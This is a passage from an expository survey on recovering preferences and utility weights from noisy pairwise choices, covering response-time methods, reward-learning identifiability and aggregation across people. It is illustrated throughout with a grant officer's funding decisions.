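Xing considers a more general model, in which attention can differ freely from one comparison to the next and the agent may lean towards an option for reasons unrelated to its score. In the grant officer's case, the log-odds of funding the first project are

η + w·d/s

where both η and s can take a different value for every pair. The term η is a default, such as a tendency to fund whichever project is at the top of the file. Low attention to a pair means a large s.

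Without further restrictions, any weights in this model are consistent with the observed choices. For any candidate weights v and any noise scales, setting η to the observed log-odds minus v·d/s reproduces the record exactly. Suppose the log-odds are 1 at both (1, −2) and (0, 1), and s = 1. Weights of (3, 1) fit with no defaults. Weights of (−3, −1), which belong to an officer who dislikes both benefits, fit equally well if the default is 2 at each pair.

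If the observer can rule out defaults, the weights only have to predict the majority at each pair. Weights of (30, 1) give score differences of 28 and 1, and noise scales of 28 and 1 turn these into the observed log-odds. Any positive weights with a ratio above 2 also fit, given suitable noise scales. The median condition allows the same set of weights, so when the noise can differ freely between pairs, the sizes of the majorities provide no information about the weights.

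If a default depends only on the order of the projects, the observer can cancel it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds of choosing a given project. Averaging does not cancel a default that stays with the project, such as a preference for proposals in a familiar format. Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry model can fit such defaults perfectly by including them in the options' scores, so a good fit doesn't rule them out.

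### Choices under a deadline

The observer can learn more if the noise and the defaults vary in a restricted way. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, study an agent whose noise depends on the time available to decide. For two options a and b and a deadline t, their model gives log-odds of

(u(a) − u(b))/λ(t) + α(a) − α(b)

Here u is the agent's stable utility, α is an initial bias towards each option, and λ(t) is a noise scale that falls from infinity towards zero as t increases. The paper gives conditions on choice probabilities that hold if and only if the model is correct, so an observer can test the model.

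The model's illustrative example is a person choosing between QR codes that pay one euro for each black square. With no time to look, the person's choices reflect only their initial bias. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and always picks the best code. The choice frequencies depend on how much the codes' payoffs differ only when the deadline is between these extremes.

Comparing choices at two deadlines removes the initial bias. For a given pair, the change in log-odds from deadline t₁ to t₂ is the utility difference multiplied by 1/λ(t₂) − 1/λ(t₁), a factor that is the same for every pair. If the grant officer's noise scale is 4 when she has a minute and 1 when she has an hour, the log-odds for each pair change by 0.75 times the utility difference, whatever her initial bias on that pair.

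| d | Score difference | Bias | Log-odds after a minute | Log-odds after an hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An observer who saw only the choices after an hour and ignored the bias would estimate weights of (3, 0.75), a ratio of 4. The changes in the last column are equal, so the two score differences are also equal, which gives the correct ratio of 3. The observer doesn't need to know λ at either deadline.

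This calculation is valid only if extra time reduces the noise equally on every pair. Suppose the officer can judge health benefits in a minute but needs the full hour for nature benefits. Then the log-odds at (0, 1) will change more than those at (1, 0) for the same score difference, and the observer will overestimate her nature weight.

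## Evidence beyond the choice: response times and other measures of strength

Suppose the grant officer compares two projects with d = (1, −2), so that her weights of (3, 1) give the first project a lead of 1 point. This time the noise is lopsided. On 40 per cent of days it adds 3 points to the first project's lead, and on the other 60 per cent it subtracts 2. The noise averages zero, so the average lead is still 1:

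0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1

Yet she funds the first project only 40 per cent of the time. An observer relying on the median condition would conclude that the second project scores higher and that the weight ratio is below 2. A longer record would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

### Why frequencies alone reveal no preference

The example illustrates a general result. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) write that preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. The working version (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the result formally. It covers every model in which the noise averages zero for each pair but can otherwise have any distribution, which may differ between pairs. If the agent chooses each option at least occasionally, then for any two options, some of these models fit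 the choices and rank the first higher, while others fit equally well and rank the second higher.

This is because a choice frequency shows how often the day's lead is positive, but not how large it is. Even a frequency of 99 per cent doesn't guarantee that the average lead is positive. If the first project leads by 1 point on 99 per cent of days and trails by 199 points on the rest, its average lead is −1. The theorem excludes this distribution because it has a gap, but spreading a tiny probability over the gap would remove it and barely change the average.

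The result depends on defining the better option as the one with the higher average, whereas the median condition uses the middle value of the day's lead. If the officer's tastes change from day to day, the average is arguably the right measure, because it gives more weight to the days on which she cares a lot. If the noise is misperception, it isn't obvious that her errors have a mean of zero rather than a median of zero, and we can't tell from the choice frequencies.

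### Inferring strength from speed

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer solve this by recording how long each choice takes. They assume a decision takes r(|V|) minutes, where V is the first project's lead on that day, noise included, and r is a decreasing function. Psychologists call r the chronometric function. The observer doesn't need a formula for r.

Let p be the probability that the officer funds the first project. Let T₁(t) be the share of those decisions that take at most t minutes, and T₂(t) the same share for decisions to fund the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the first project is at least as good on average if

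(1 − p)T₂(t) ≤ pT₁(t) for every t

In words, the officer must have funded the first project at least as often as the second within any given time limit. Decisions for the second project can still be somewhat faster. If p is 0.6 and she makes half of her decisions for the first project within five minutes, she can make up to 75 per cent of her decisions for the second in that time.

To see why this works, let v be the lead that takes exactly t minutes. She funds the first project within t minutes when V is at least v, and the second when V is at most −v. The condition therefore means that large leads for the first project are at least as common as equally large leads for the second, at every size. The average of V is

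∫ [Prob(V ≥ v) − Prob(V ≤ −v)] dv

taken over all positive v, so it can't be negative.

In the opening example, suppose that a choice with a lead of v points takes r(v) = 12/v minutes, so a 4-point lead takes 3 minutes and a 1-point lead takes 12. Within five minutes, the officer has funded the first project on 40 per cent of days and the second on none. The condition for preferring the second project therefore fails, and the observer avoids the wrong conclusion. But the condition for preferring the first also fails, because within an hour the officer has funded the second on 60 per cent of days and the first on only 40.

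An observer who knows only that r is decreasing can't settle this case, because the three-minute decisions might reflect a lead of 1.2 points instead of 4, which would make the average −0.12. An observer who knew r exactly could convert both times into leads and calculate the average of 1. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, show that such an observer could recover the whole distribution of V, and work out which of its properties an observer with weaker knowledge of r can still detect.

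The condition also gives the right result for the officer who was equally likely to draw the weights (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) or (2, 1, 3), and whose majority choices between three projects formed a cycle. Her average weights are (2, 2, 2), so the three projects tie on average. In each pair, the project she chooses more often leads by 1 point when she chooses it, while the other project leads by 2 points when she chooses that one. Her minority choices are therefore faster, so the condition reveals no preference in any of the three pairs.

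The condition often holds more widely than these cases suggest. If the noise is symmetric, as in the logit and probit models, it always holds for the better option. It also holds in standard drift-diffusion models, in which the agent accumulates noisy evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold. An analyst who believes the logit model therefore loses nothing by using the condition, at least when the record is long. In the usual symmetric models, this remains true if response times have additional variation, as long as that variation is independent of V.

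### Comparing score gaps across pairs

With symmetric noise, majority choices show which option is better, and response times can also be used to compare score gaps. Let θ be the time by which the officer has funded the better project on half of all occasions, including those on which she funds the other one. Because the noise is symmetric, the day's lead exceeds the true score gap exactly half the time, so θ = r(gap), and a smaller θ means a larger gap.

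Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, use this to rank options that nobody has compared directly. If two projects both beat a third, the one with the smaller θ is better. For each pair, θ is a percentile of the response times for the decisions in which she funds the better project, and which percentile it is depends on how often she does so. It is the 62.5th if she funds the better project 80 per cent of the time, and the 83rd if she funds it 60 per cent of the time. Comparing average response times could give the wrong ranking.

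This method allows the noise to differ between pairs. The officer described earlier finds (0, 1) easier to judge than (1, −2), so a logit model with a single noise scale gave a weight ratio of 2.3 instead of the correct 3. Her score gap is 1 point at both pairs, so θ is the same at both, and this method gives the correct ratio. However, this assumes that r is the same for both pairs, and a comparison that is easier to judge may also be quicker for the same gap.

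If the observer also assumes a common symmetric link for every pair, response times can predict exact choice probabilities for new pairs without a formula for the link. Suppose projects A, B and C have scores of 22, 21 and 20. With logistic noise and s = 1, the officer funds A over C 88.1 per cent of the time and B over C 73.1 per cent of the time. With r(v) = 12/v, θ for B against C is 12 minutes. The observer then counts how often she funds A over C within 12 minutes. She does so when A's noisy lead over C is at least 1 point, which is B's true lead over C. Because the noise has the same distribution for every pair, this happens as often as A beats B, which is 73.1 per cent of the time. Without the times, the observer would have to assume a link. A probit link, for example, would give about 71 per cent from the same two frequencies.

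None of this evidence determines the length of w. An officer with weights (3, 1), s = 1 and r(v) = 12/v makes the same choices in the same times as one with weights (6, 2), s = 2 and r(v) = 24/v.

### How well the predictions work

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of choices between snacks. According to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, it correctly predicted 81 per cent of choices not used to infer preferences.

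Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tested the method on two existing datasets in which people chose repeatedly between risky prospects. They compared it with standard ones that assume a formula for the utility of money and a distribution for the noise. The response-time method correctly predicted 76 per cent of new choices in the first dataset and 72 per cent in the second. None of the standard methods exceeded 60 per cent in the first or 59 per cent in the second.

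Some of these gains may not come from the response times, because the standard methods also assume that each person's preferences follow a formula, while the response-time method only ranks the options. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed a common link to predict choice frequencies, the response-time method lost its advantage, although no single standard method did better in both datasets.

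### ResponseRank

These methods need many repetitions of each pair, but the records that developers use to train language models often contain each comparison only once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times or other signs of preference strength to learn from such records.

ResponseRank first sorts the comparisons into groups in which response speeds are likely to be comparable, such as all the comparisons by one person. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and ignores the exact times. It then adds an imaginary comparison with a utility gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking, and fits utilities to make the whole ranking probable. It calculates this probability with the Plackett–Luce model, which applies the softmax rule repeatedly to choose the top comparison and then each later one from those that remain.

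Suppose one group contains two of the grant officer's choices, with score gaps of 3 and 1 in favour of the project she funded. The probability that the larger gap ranks first, the smaller second and the imaginary comparison last is

e³/(e³ + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.62

If the two choices swapped places, the probability would be 0.11. The fit therefore favours utilities with larger gaps for faster choices. The imaginary comparison makes the fit favour a positive gap for every chosen option. With only one real comparison in a group, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice.

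Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated agents with known utilities, some of whom made errors in about 8 per cent of choices. It performed as well as a Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Shuffling the response times made its results clearly worse, which shows that the method was using information in the times.

With real people, however, response times were of little use. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared texts, with four judgements for each comparison. They suggest that response times may have helped little because the workers also spent time rating the strength of their preference, judging the texts in several categories and justifying their answers.

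Agreement between the four judgements worked much better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of the trained model, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. It also matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons. But agreement among four people is itself a choice frequency, so this improvement is not evidence that measures other than choices help. Using the workers' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

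In a brief appendix discussion of identifiability, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet. They say that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of comparisons by strength are enough to identify the utility function up to a linear transformation, as choice probabilities are in Debreu's theorem. Such rankings would therefore identify the direction of the grant officer's weights but not their length. The fitted utilities do have a definite size, but it comes from the amount of randomness built into the Plackett–Luce formula. The researchers measure success by the correlation between the true and fitted sizes of utility gaps, and this correlation would stay the same if the model doubled every gap.

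### Money, lotteries and repeated questions

Adding money as an attribute lets us express the other weights in dollars. Suppose the officer also considers each project's cost, and every thousand dollars lowers the score by 0.05 points. A point of health benefit is then worth 3/0.05 = 60 thousand dollars to her, and a point of nature benefit 20 thousand. These values are ratios of weights, so they don't depend on her noise scale.

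An observer who knows the link can also express the noise in dollars. With s = 1, the noise is 1/0.05 = 20 thousand dollars. But this figure comes from the choice frequencies and the assumed link, and including cost only changes its unit. Using dollars to compare how much two officers care about health requires the further assumption that a dollar matters equally to both.

Choices between lotteries provide information about the curvature of utility. Suppose the officer is indifferent between a project that will certainly deliver 5 points of health benefit and one that will deliver 10 points with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. If she maximises expected utility, then

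u(5) − u(0) = 0.7 × (u(10) − u(0))

so the first five points add more utility than the next five. The linear score would have made her indifferent at a probability of 0.5. But multiplying u by 100 leaves the equation true, so lotteries do not fix the unit of utility either.

The missing unit matters in an example that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use to show how asymmetric noise can arise naturally. An agent chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 for each choice. The agent chooses the lottery when α is above 1, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Yet the lottery's utility is on average about 0.05 higher than the payment's, because it sometimes exceeds the payment's by a lot.

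The sign of this average depends on the unit. The formula m^α gives a payment of 1 the same utility on every occasion. If we divide by 20^α, a payment of 20 has the same utility on every occasion instead. No choice changes, but the lottery's average lead becomes about −0.05. Response times could in principle distinguish the two versions if the same r applied throughout. The agent's fastest decisions would be for the lottery in the original version and for the sure payment in the rescaled one.

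Asking an agent the same question repeatedly measures how consistent its choices are. But the choice frequencies depend only on the score gap divided by the noise scale, so they can't show whether an inconsistent agent has a weak preference or a lot of noise.

### The timing assumption

Using response times means relying on an assumption about timing, that closer decisions take longer, instead of one about noise. Both assumptions can be doubted, but researchers can test the timing assumption directly in tasks with a right answer, whereas they can't observe the noise in utility. For example, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Outside the laboratory, a study cited by Benkert and colleagues found that journal editors take longer over a paper when its quality makes the decision close.

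When choices depend on taste, the evidence is less independent of assumptions about noise. Some of the studies that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite first estimate people's utilities with a logit model, then show that people choose faster when the estimated gap in utility is larger. The logit model makes the kind of noise assumption that response times are supposed to replace.

Benkert and colleagues used response times to work out which option people truly preferred from their choices under two presentations of a question, each of which pushed people towards a different option. They then checked their predictions against choices made under a neutral presentation. They report that the predictions were very accurate and better than those of other methods.

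To find out which of two options is better on average, the observer must assume that r is decreasing and the same for both answers. To compare score gaps between pairs, the observer must also assume that r is the same for every pair. Benkert and colleagues show how this last assumption can fail, using Amos Tversky's example of a choice between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. People decide quickly because the comparison is simple, not because they care much about the dollar.

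Comparing two agents requires r to be the same for both. The last section described two officers who make identical choices, one with weights (3, 1) and a noise scale of 2, the other with weights (1.5, 0.5) and a noise scale of 1. If r(v) = 12/v for both, the officer with the smaller weights takes twice as long, and the observer can tell them apart. But if she works twice as fast, so that her r(v) is 6/v, their response times are identical too. Benkert and colleagues suggest adjusting for personal speed with a baseline question, but they warn that this can't correct for one group finding a particular question more confusing than another group.

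Repeating a question can also change how people answer it. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants took much longer to answer the first of several identical questions in a row than the rest, probably because they had already planned their later answers. Spacing out the repetitions would reduce this problem. With grant applications, the observer would also have to separate the officer's deciding time from her reading time, because otherwise a long application could be mistaken for a close decision.

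## Which uses of inferred values need the scale

An observer who knows only that the grant officer's weights are some positive multiple of (3, 1) can work out which of two projects she scores higher, but not how often she will fund it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Data are enough for a use if all the values that fit the data lead to the same result.

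### The test

Skalse and colleagues study reward learning, in which a machine-learning system uses human feedback to infer a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. Their test works just as well for the officer's weights. Write f(w) for the unlimited record that an officer with weights w would produce, and g(w) for the result that the observer wants. Each function sorts all the possible weights into groups, which Skalse and colleagues call an invariance partition. Two sets of weights share a group under f if they would produce the same record, as in Gao's criterion, and share a group under g if they lead to the same result. The record is enough if, for all weights w and v,

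f(w) = f(v) implies g(w) = g(v)

In other words, each group under f must fit inside a single group under g.

If the officer never errs and the record covers every d, each group under f is a ray, such as all the positive multiples of (3, 1). Projects A and B rank in the same order at every point on a ray, so the record is enough to determine which has the higher score. It isn't enough to determine A's lead in score points, which changes along the ray.

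So no calculation can restore information that the observer has thrown away. An observer who keeps only the majority choice for each pair can't recover w/s later. But combining records can help. For example, the officer's choices at (1, −2) and (0, 1) together fixed her scaled weights, which neither pair could do alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always narrows the possibilities further than either does alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other.

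### Comparing whole courses of action

In reward learning, people often compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9 and a trajectory takes step x, then y, then x again, its return is

R(x) + 0.9 R(y) + 0.81 R(x) = 1.81 R(x) + 0.9 R(y)

This is a weighted score in which the rewards are the weights and the attributes are the discounted counts of each step, here 1.81 and 0.9. Comparing trajectories is therefore the same problem as the grant officer's, with one weight for every possible step.

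Skalse and colleagues first assume a logistic link with a known noise scale s and let people compare trajectories of any length, including an empty one with a return of zero. The log-odds of preferring a single step x to the empty trajectory are R(x)/s, so the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, including its size. If s were unknown, the comparisons would determine only R/s, as in the simple case.

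Comparisons of complete trajectories reveal less about the rewards. Suppose we give each state i a number Φ(i), with the same value k for every starting state, and add γΦ(j) − Φ(i) to the reward of every step from i to j. Along a trajectory that never ends, each added γΦ(j) cancels against the discounted −Φ(j) from the next step, leaving only −k. Every return shifts by this same amount, so no comparison changes. The available attribute differences d don't span the space, because this change to the rewards is perpendicular to all of them.

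Error-free comparisons don't determine the scale, as with the officer's weights, but here they may not determine the ratios either. If every trajectory ends after one step, the comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are positive, so rewards of 1, 2 and 10 fit as well as rewards of 1, 9 and 10. An agent might then have to choose between the middle outcome for certain and an equal chance of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, which is better than 2 but worse than 9, so the comparisons don't show which action is best. Letting people compare lotteries over trajectories would determine the ratios, but not the scale.

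Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative here than error-free ones, but only because we know the link function. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

A record of an agent's choices may also be enough in one environment but not in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability, and an observer sees only which actions the agent chooses. Those choices depend on the action's average reward, so rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4) for the two outcomes fit equally well. In a new environment where the action always leads to outcome 1, its reward could be 4 or 0. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function learned from such data can be completely wrong wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities.

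### What each use needs

The next table applies the test to several uses. The weights in the first two columns fit the same choices. Those in the third have the same direction but belong to a more decisive officer. Project D has an equal chance of delivering 10 points of health benefit or nothing, and project E delivers 4 points of health benefit and 2 of nature benefit for certain.

| Use | w = (3, 1), s = 1 | w = (0.75, 0.25), s = 0.25 | w = (6, 2), s = 1 | What it needs |
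|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of A and B | A | A | A | Direction |
| Pick the higher expected score, D or E | D | D | D | Direction |
| Predict how often she funds A over B | 73% | 73% | 88% | w/s |
| Decide whether A still wins after a fixed penalty of 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Length of w |
| Add A's lead over B to another officer's | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | A scale shared with the other officer |

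The second row needs only the direction because the score is linear, so the average score is the weights multiplied by the average attributes. In the first column, D's expected score is 15 and E's is 14, and the other columns multiply both by the same factor. For the same reason, the direction is enough to rank a long list of projects or choose the best set that a budget allows.

Forecasting choice frequencies requires w/s, and s must stay the same. If the officer moves to a quieter office and her noise scale halves, the chance that she funds A rises from 73 to 88 per cent, although her favourite has not changed.

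### Learned scores and fixed penalties

Suppose the agency automates its decisions with the officer's inferred score, but subtracts 0.5 points from any applicant who has missed a reporting deadline. Project A's applicant has missed one. With weights of (3, 1), A leads B by 1 point and still wins. If the analyst reported the same officer's weights as (0.75, 0.25), the lead would be 0.25 points and B would win. For a penalty λ and any positive c,

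c(w·d) − λ = c(w·d − λ/c)

Multiplying the learned score by c has the same effect on the decision as dividing the penalty by c. We therefore can't interpret the size of a penalty without knowing how the analyst normalised the score.

The agency could avoid this problem by including missed deadlines as an attribute in the comparisons it shows the officer. It could then infer from her choices how much weight she gives a missed deadline relative to health and nature, and it would need only the direction of the weight vector with this added entry. But the penalty would then reflect the officer's values. If the agency wants to impose its own penalty, it has to decide how many points of health benefit should offset a missed deadline.

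Designers of learning systems often use a penalty of this kind to stop a system from always taking the same action. The system maximises its expected score plus α times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly the choices are spread, so it is zero when the system always picks the same option and highest when all options are equally likely. For a single choice between A and B, the best policy is to pick A with probability

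1/(1 + e^(−(w·d)/α))

With α = 1, the weights in the table's three columns make the system pick A 73, 56 and 88 per cent of the time. For longer tasks, Skalse and colleagues show that rescaling the rewards changes the policy, except in trivial cases. Error-free comparisons are therefore not enough to choose such a policy. A designer could instead fix the amount of entropy and maximise the score subject to that limit, since multiplying the score by a positive number would then leave the policy unchanged.

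### Adding values across agents

Two officers, Ana and Ben, must make a joint decision. Ana has weights (3, 1) and a noise scale of 1. Ben has weights (1, 3) and a noise scale of 0.5. An observer with unlimited records of their choices and the right link function recovers their scaled weights, (3, 1) for Ana and (2, 6) for Ben.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Total | Joint choice at d = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
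| Add scaled weights | (3, 1) | (2, 6) | (5, 7) | Second project |
| Add weights that sum to 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | (1, 1) | Tie |

The scaled rule favours nature because Ben is more consistent. Whether that is right depends on how a point of Ben's score compares with a point of Ana's. If the two are worth the same, the weights we gave the officers add up to (4, 4), a tie. If a point of Ben's is worth two of Ana's, his weights in her units are (2, 6), the total is (5, 7), and the scaled rule is right. If it is worth half of one of hers, his weights are (0.5, 1.5), the total is (3.5, 2.5), and the officers should choose the first project. All three cases fit the choices perfectly, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell which one holds.

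The joint decision depends only on the direction of the total, but that direction depends on the relative lengths of the officers' weight vectors. Adding scaled weights is justified if one unit of noise represents the same amount of welfare for everyone. This might be plausible if the noise came from similar unobserved benefits, but not if Ben is just more careful. In that case, adding the scaled weights would give a careful officer who hardly cares about the outcome more influence than a hurried one who cares a lot.

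Making the weights sum to 1 assumes that the difference between a project scoring 10 on both benefits and one scoring 0 on both matters equally to the two officers. This could be a reasonable way to give them equal influence, but it isn't evidence about how much either cares. The result also depends on the attribute scales. If the agency records health from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, Ana's scaled weights become (0.3, 1) and Ben's become (0.2, 6). Making each pair sum to 1 and then adding the pairs gives about (0.26, 1.74), or (2.6, 1.7) on the old scale. The tie has become a preference for health, although neither officer's preferences have changed. Adding the scaled weights without normalizing them still gives (5, 7) on the old scale.

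In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study this problem for AI systems whose decisions affect many people. They assume linear utilities and logistic choices, fit a weight vector to each person, and add the vectors after multiplying each by a social welfare weight, which determines how much that person counts. They justify the addition with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. If the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

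The theorem supports using a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. With equal welfare weights, the weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's scaled vectors favours nature. With welfare weights of 2/3 for Ana and 1/3 for Ben, the weighted sum is (2.67, 2.67), a tie. Halving Ben's vector has the same effect as halving his welfare weight, so any choice of welfare weights depends on what the vectors' lengths mean. Equal welfare weights on scaled vectors treat people equally only if their noise is comparable.

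The same ambiguity affects how we read the data from Wojtowicz and colleagues, who fitted people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley dilemmas and answers from language models. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether each feature was good or bad but differed in the size of its fitted weight. Because the fitted weights are w/s, some of that difference could come from how consistently people chose.

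### Voting and protection from harm

Adding fitted vectors also rewards exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a developer trains one model on everyone's pooled noisy answers, as in the usual method of tuning language models to human feedback, each person gains by answering as if their weight vector were longer. Ben would do better still by pretending to have a noise scale of 0.25, and however much he exaggerated, he could gain more by exaggerating further.

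Voting on each decision separately removes this incentive. Each person reports only which option they prefer, and an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting under such a rule. The rule needs only the direction of each person's weights, but it can't take strength of preference into account. If two officers slightly prefer one project and a third strongly prefers the other, the majority's project wins however much the third officer stands to lose.

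A related rule, which picks one person at random to decide, produced total welfare between 16 and 42 per cent below the highest possible across the four datasets. These percentages come from adding fitted vectors, so they too depend on the assumption that the vectors' lengths are comparable.

Some protections for individuals need no common scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a person's welfare relative to a system that tosses a coin for every decision, and they consider several minimum levels that a designer could guarantee:

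- A rule that nobody does worse than under the coin toss depends only on the sign of each person's welfare, so their direction is enough.
- A rule that nobody loses more than 5 per cent of their own best possible welfare also needs only their direction, because lengthening their weights multiplies both quantities equally.
- A rule that raises the welfare of the worst-off person as high as possible needs a common scale, because it has to compare people to find out who is worst off.

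Even with one of the first two guarantees in place, maximising total welfare still requires comparable lengths.

### Weights and temperature in a personalisation method

To blend language models for a user, Shen and colleagues have to separate the user's weights from the noise scale, which they call the choice temperature. Because they require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, the scaled weights β = w/s determine both:

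s = 1/(β₁ + … + β_m) and w = sβ

The constraint makes the answer unique by attributing any weak response to noise. Suppose one user has weights (0.3, 0.1) and a noise scale of 1, while another has weights (3, 1) and a noise scale of 10. The first user hardly cares about either quality, but the second does care and chooses erratically. Both have β = (0.3, 0.1), so the method assigns both users weights of (0.75, 0.25) and a temperature of 2.5.

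The temperature also depends on how the method measures differences between texts. Shen and colleagues first divide each quality score by its standard deviation in a separate sample, then divide each attribute difference by its largest entry, which discards its size. For the grant officer, the second division would turn both (1, −2) and (5, −10) into (0.5, −1), so the model would have to give both pairs the same choice probability. With fixed weights and s = 1, she would fund the first project 73 per cent of the time for the first pair and 99 per cent for the second.

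Non-negative weights can't represent users who dislike one of the qualities, such as a reader who prefers less detail. Shen and colleagues compared their method with an adapted one that allows negative coefficients. After 100 choices, simulated users preferred the adapted method's texts in 67 to 84 per cent of decided comparisons, depending on the task. The adapted method also combines the models differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction to non-negative weights matters.

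How the scale is divided between weights and temperature matters little for blending, because the blending coefficients must sum to 1, so the method uses w and discards s. Two users with the same direction should get the same blend, whether they are apathetic or erratic. After 100 choices, simulated users preferred their personalised blend to an equal blend in 64 to 92 per cent of decided comparisons. But knowing the direction exactly would not guarantee the best blend. Shen and colleagues must also assume that using a user's weights as blending coefficients produces the texts that the user would score highest, and this doesn't always hold when models are combined.

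### Is inconsistency an error?

So far we have treated s as noise that an adviser or an automated system should remove. But an agent may want some of the variation, as Agranov and Ortoleva argued about most of their participants. The entropy formula shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Suppose the grant officer never errs but values variety, so that she chooses P to maximise

P(w·d) + s × entropy(P)

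Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = w·d/s, which is the logistic link. The same choice frequencies can therefore come from an officer who makes logistic errors, where s measures the error, or from one who deliberately varies her choices, where s measures how much she values variety.

The difference matters if the agency replaces her with a rule that always funds A over B. With s = 1, she currently funds A 73.1 per cent of the time. If her variation is error, the rule raises her average lead over always funding B from 0.73 to 1 point. If she values variety, her current policy is worth 1.31 points on the same measure, including 0.58 for entropy, so the rule leaves her 0.31 points worse off. Even picking the best policy then requires knowing s relative to w, not just the direction of w.

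An observer who tries to learn both an agent's values and how those values produce behaviour from a single stream of data will always face degenerate solutions that fit the data but have the wrong values. Preferring the simplest combination of values and behaviour doesn't remove them. This general result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), as summarised by Skalse and Abate in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

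The officer's record, for example, fits weights of (3, 1) with logistic errors, but it also fits weights of (−3, −1) with a tendency to choose the project she scores lower. This second explanation adds little more than a minus sign to the formula. The median condition excludes it, but only by assuming that she usually chooses what she values more. We can't test that assumption from any record of her choices without making another assumption about how she chooses.

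One response is to learn the agent's behavioural model separately from its values. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the two in separate steps, but found significant practical difficulties. An observer could first measure the grant officer's errors on questions with right answers, such as which project would treat more patients. The added information would avoid the impossibility result, but the observer would have to assume that she errs in the same way when she weighs health against nature.

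Other researchers build known human tendencies into the model, such as risk aversion or impatience that changes with delay. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the inferred values, and a more accurate one reduced them. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be completely right, so they study how much error in the model each method can tolerate.

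Skalse and Abate note that a system built only to imitate someone doesn't need to recover that person's true intentions. Similarly, we can forecast the officer's decisions without knowing whether she errs or values variety, as long as she keeps choosing in the same way. But to correct her decisions, we first need to know which it is. Asking her whether she would accept a rule that always funds A would help, but only if we assume her answer reflects her values better than her choices do.
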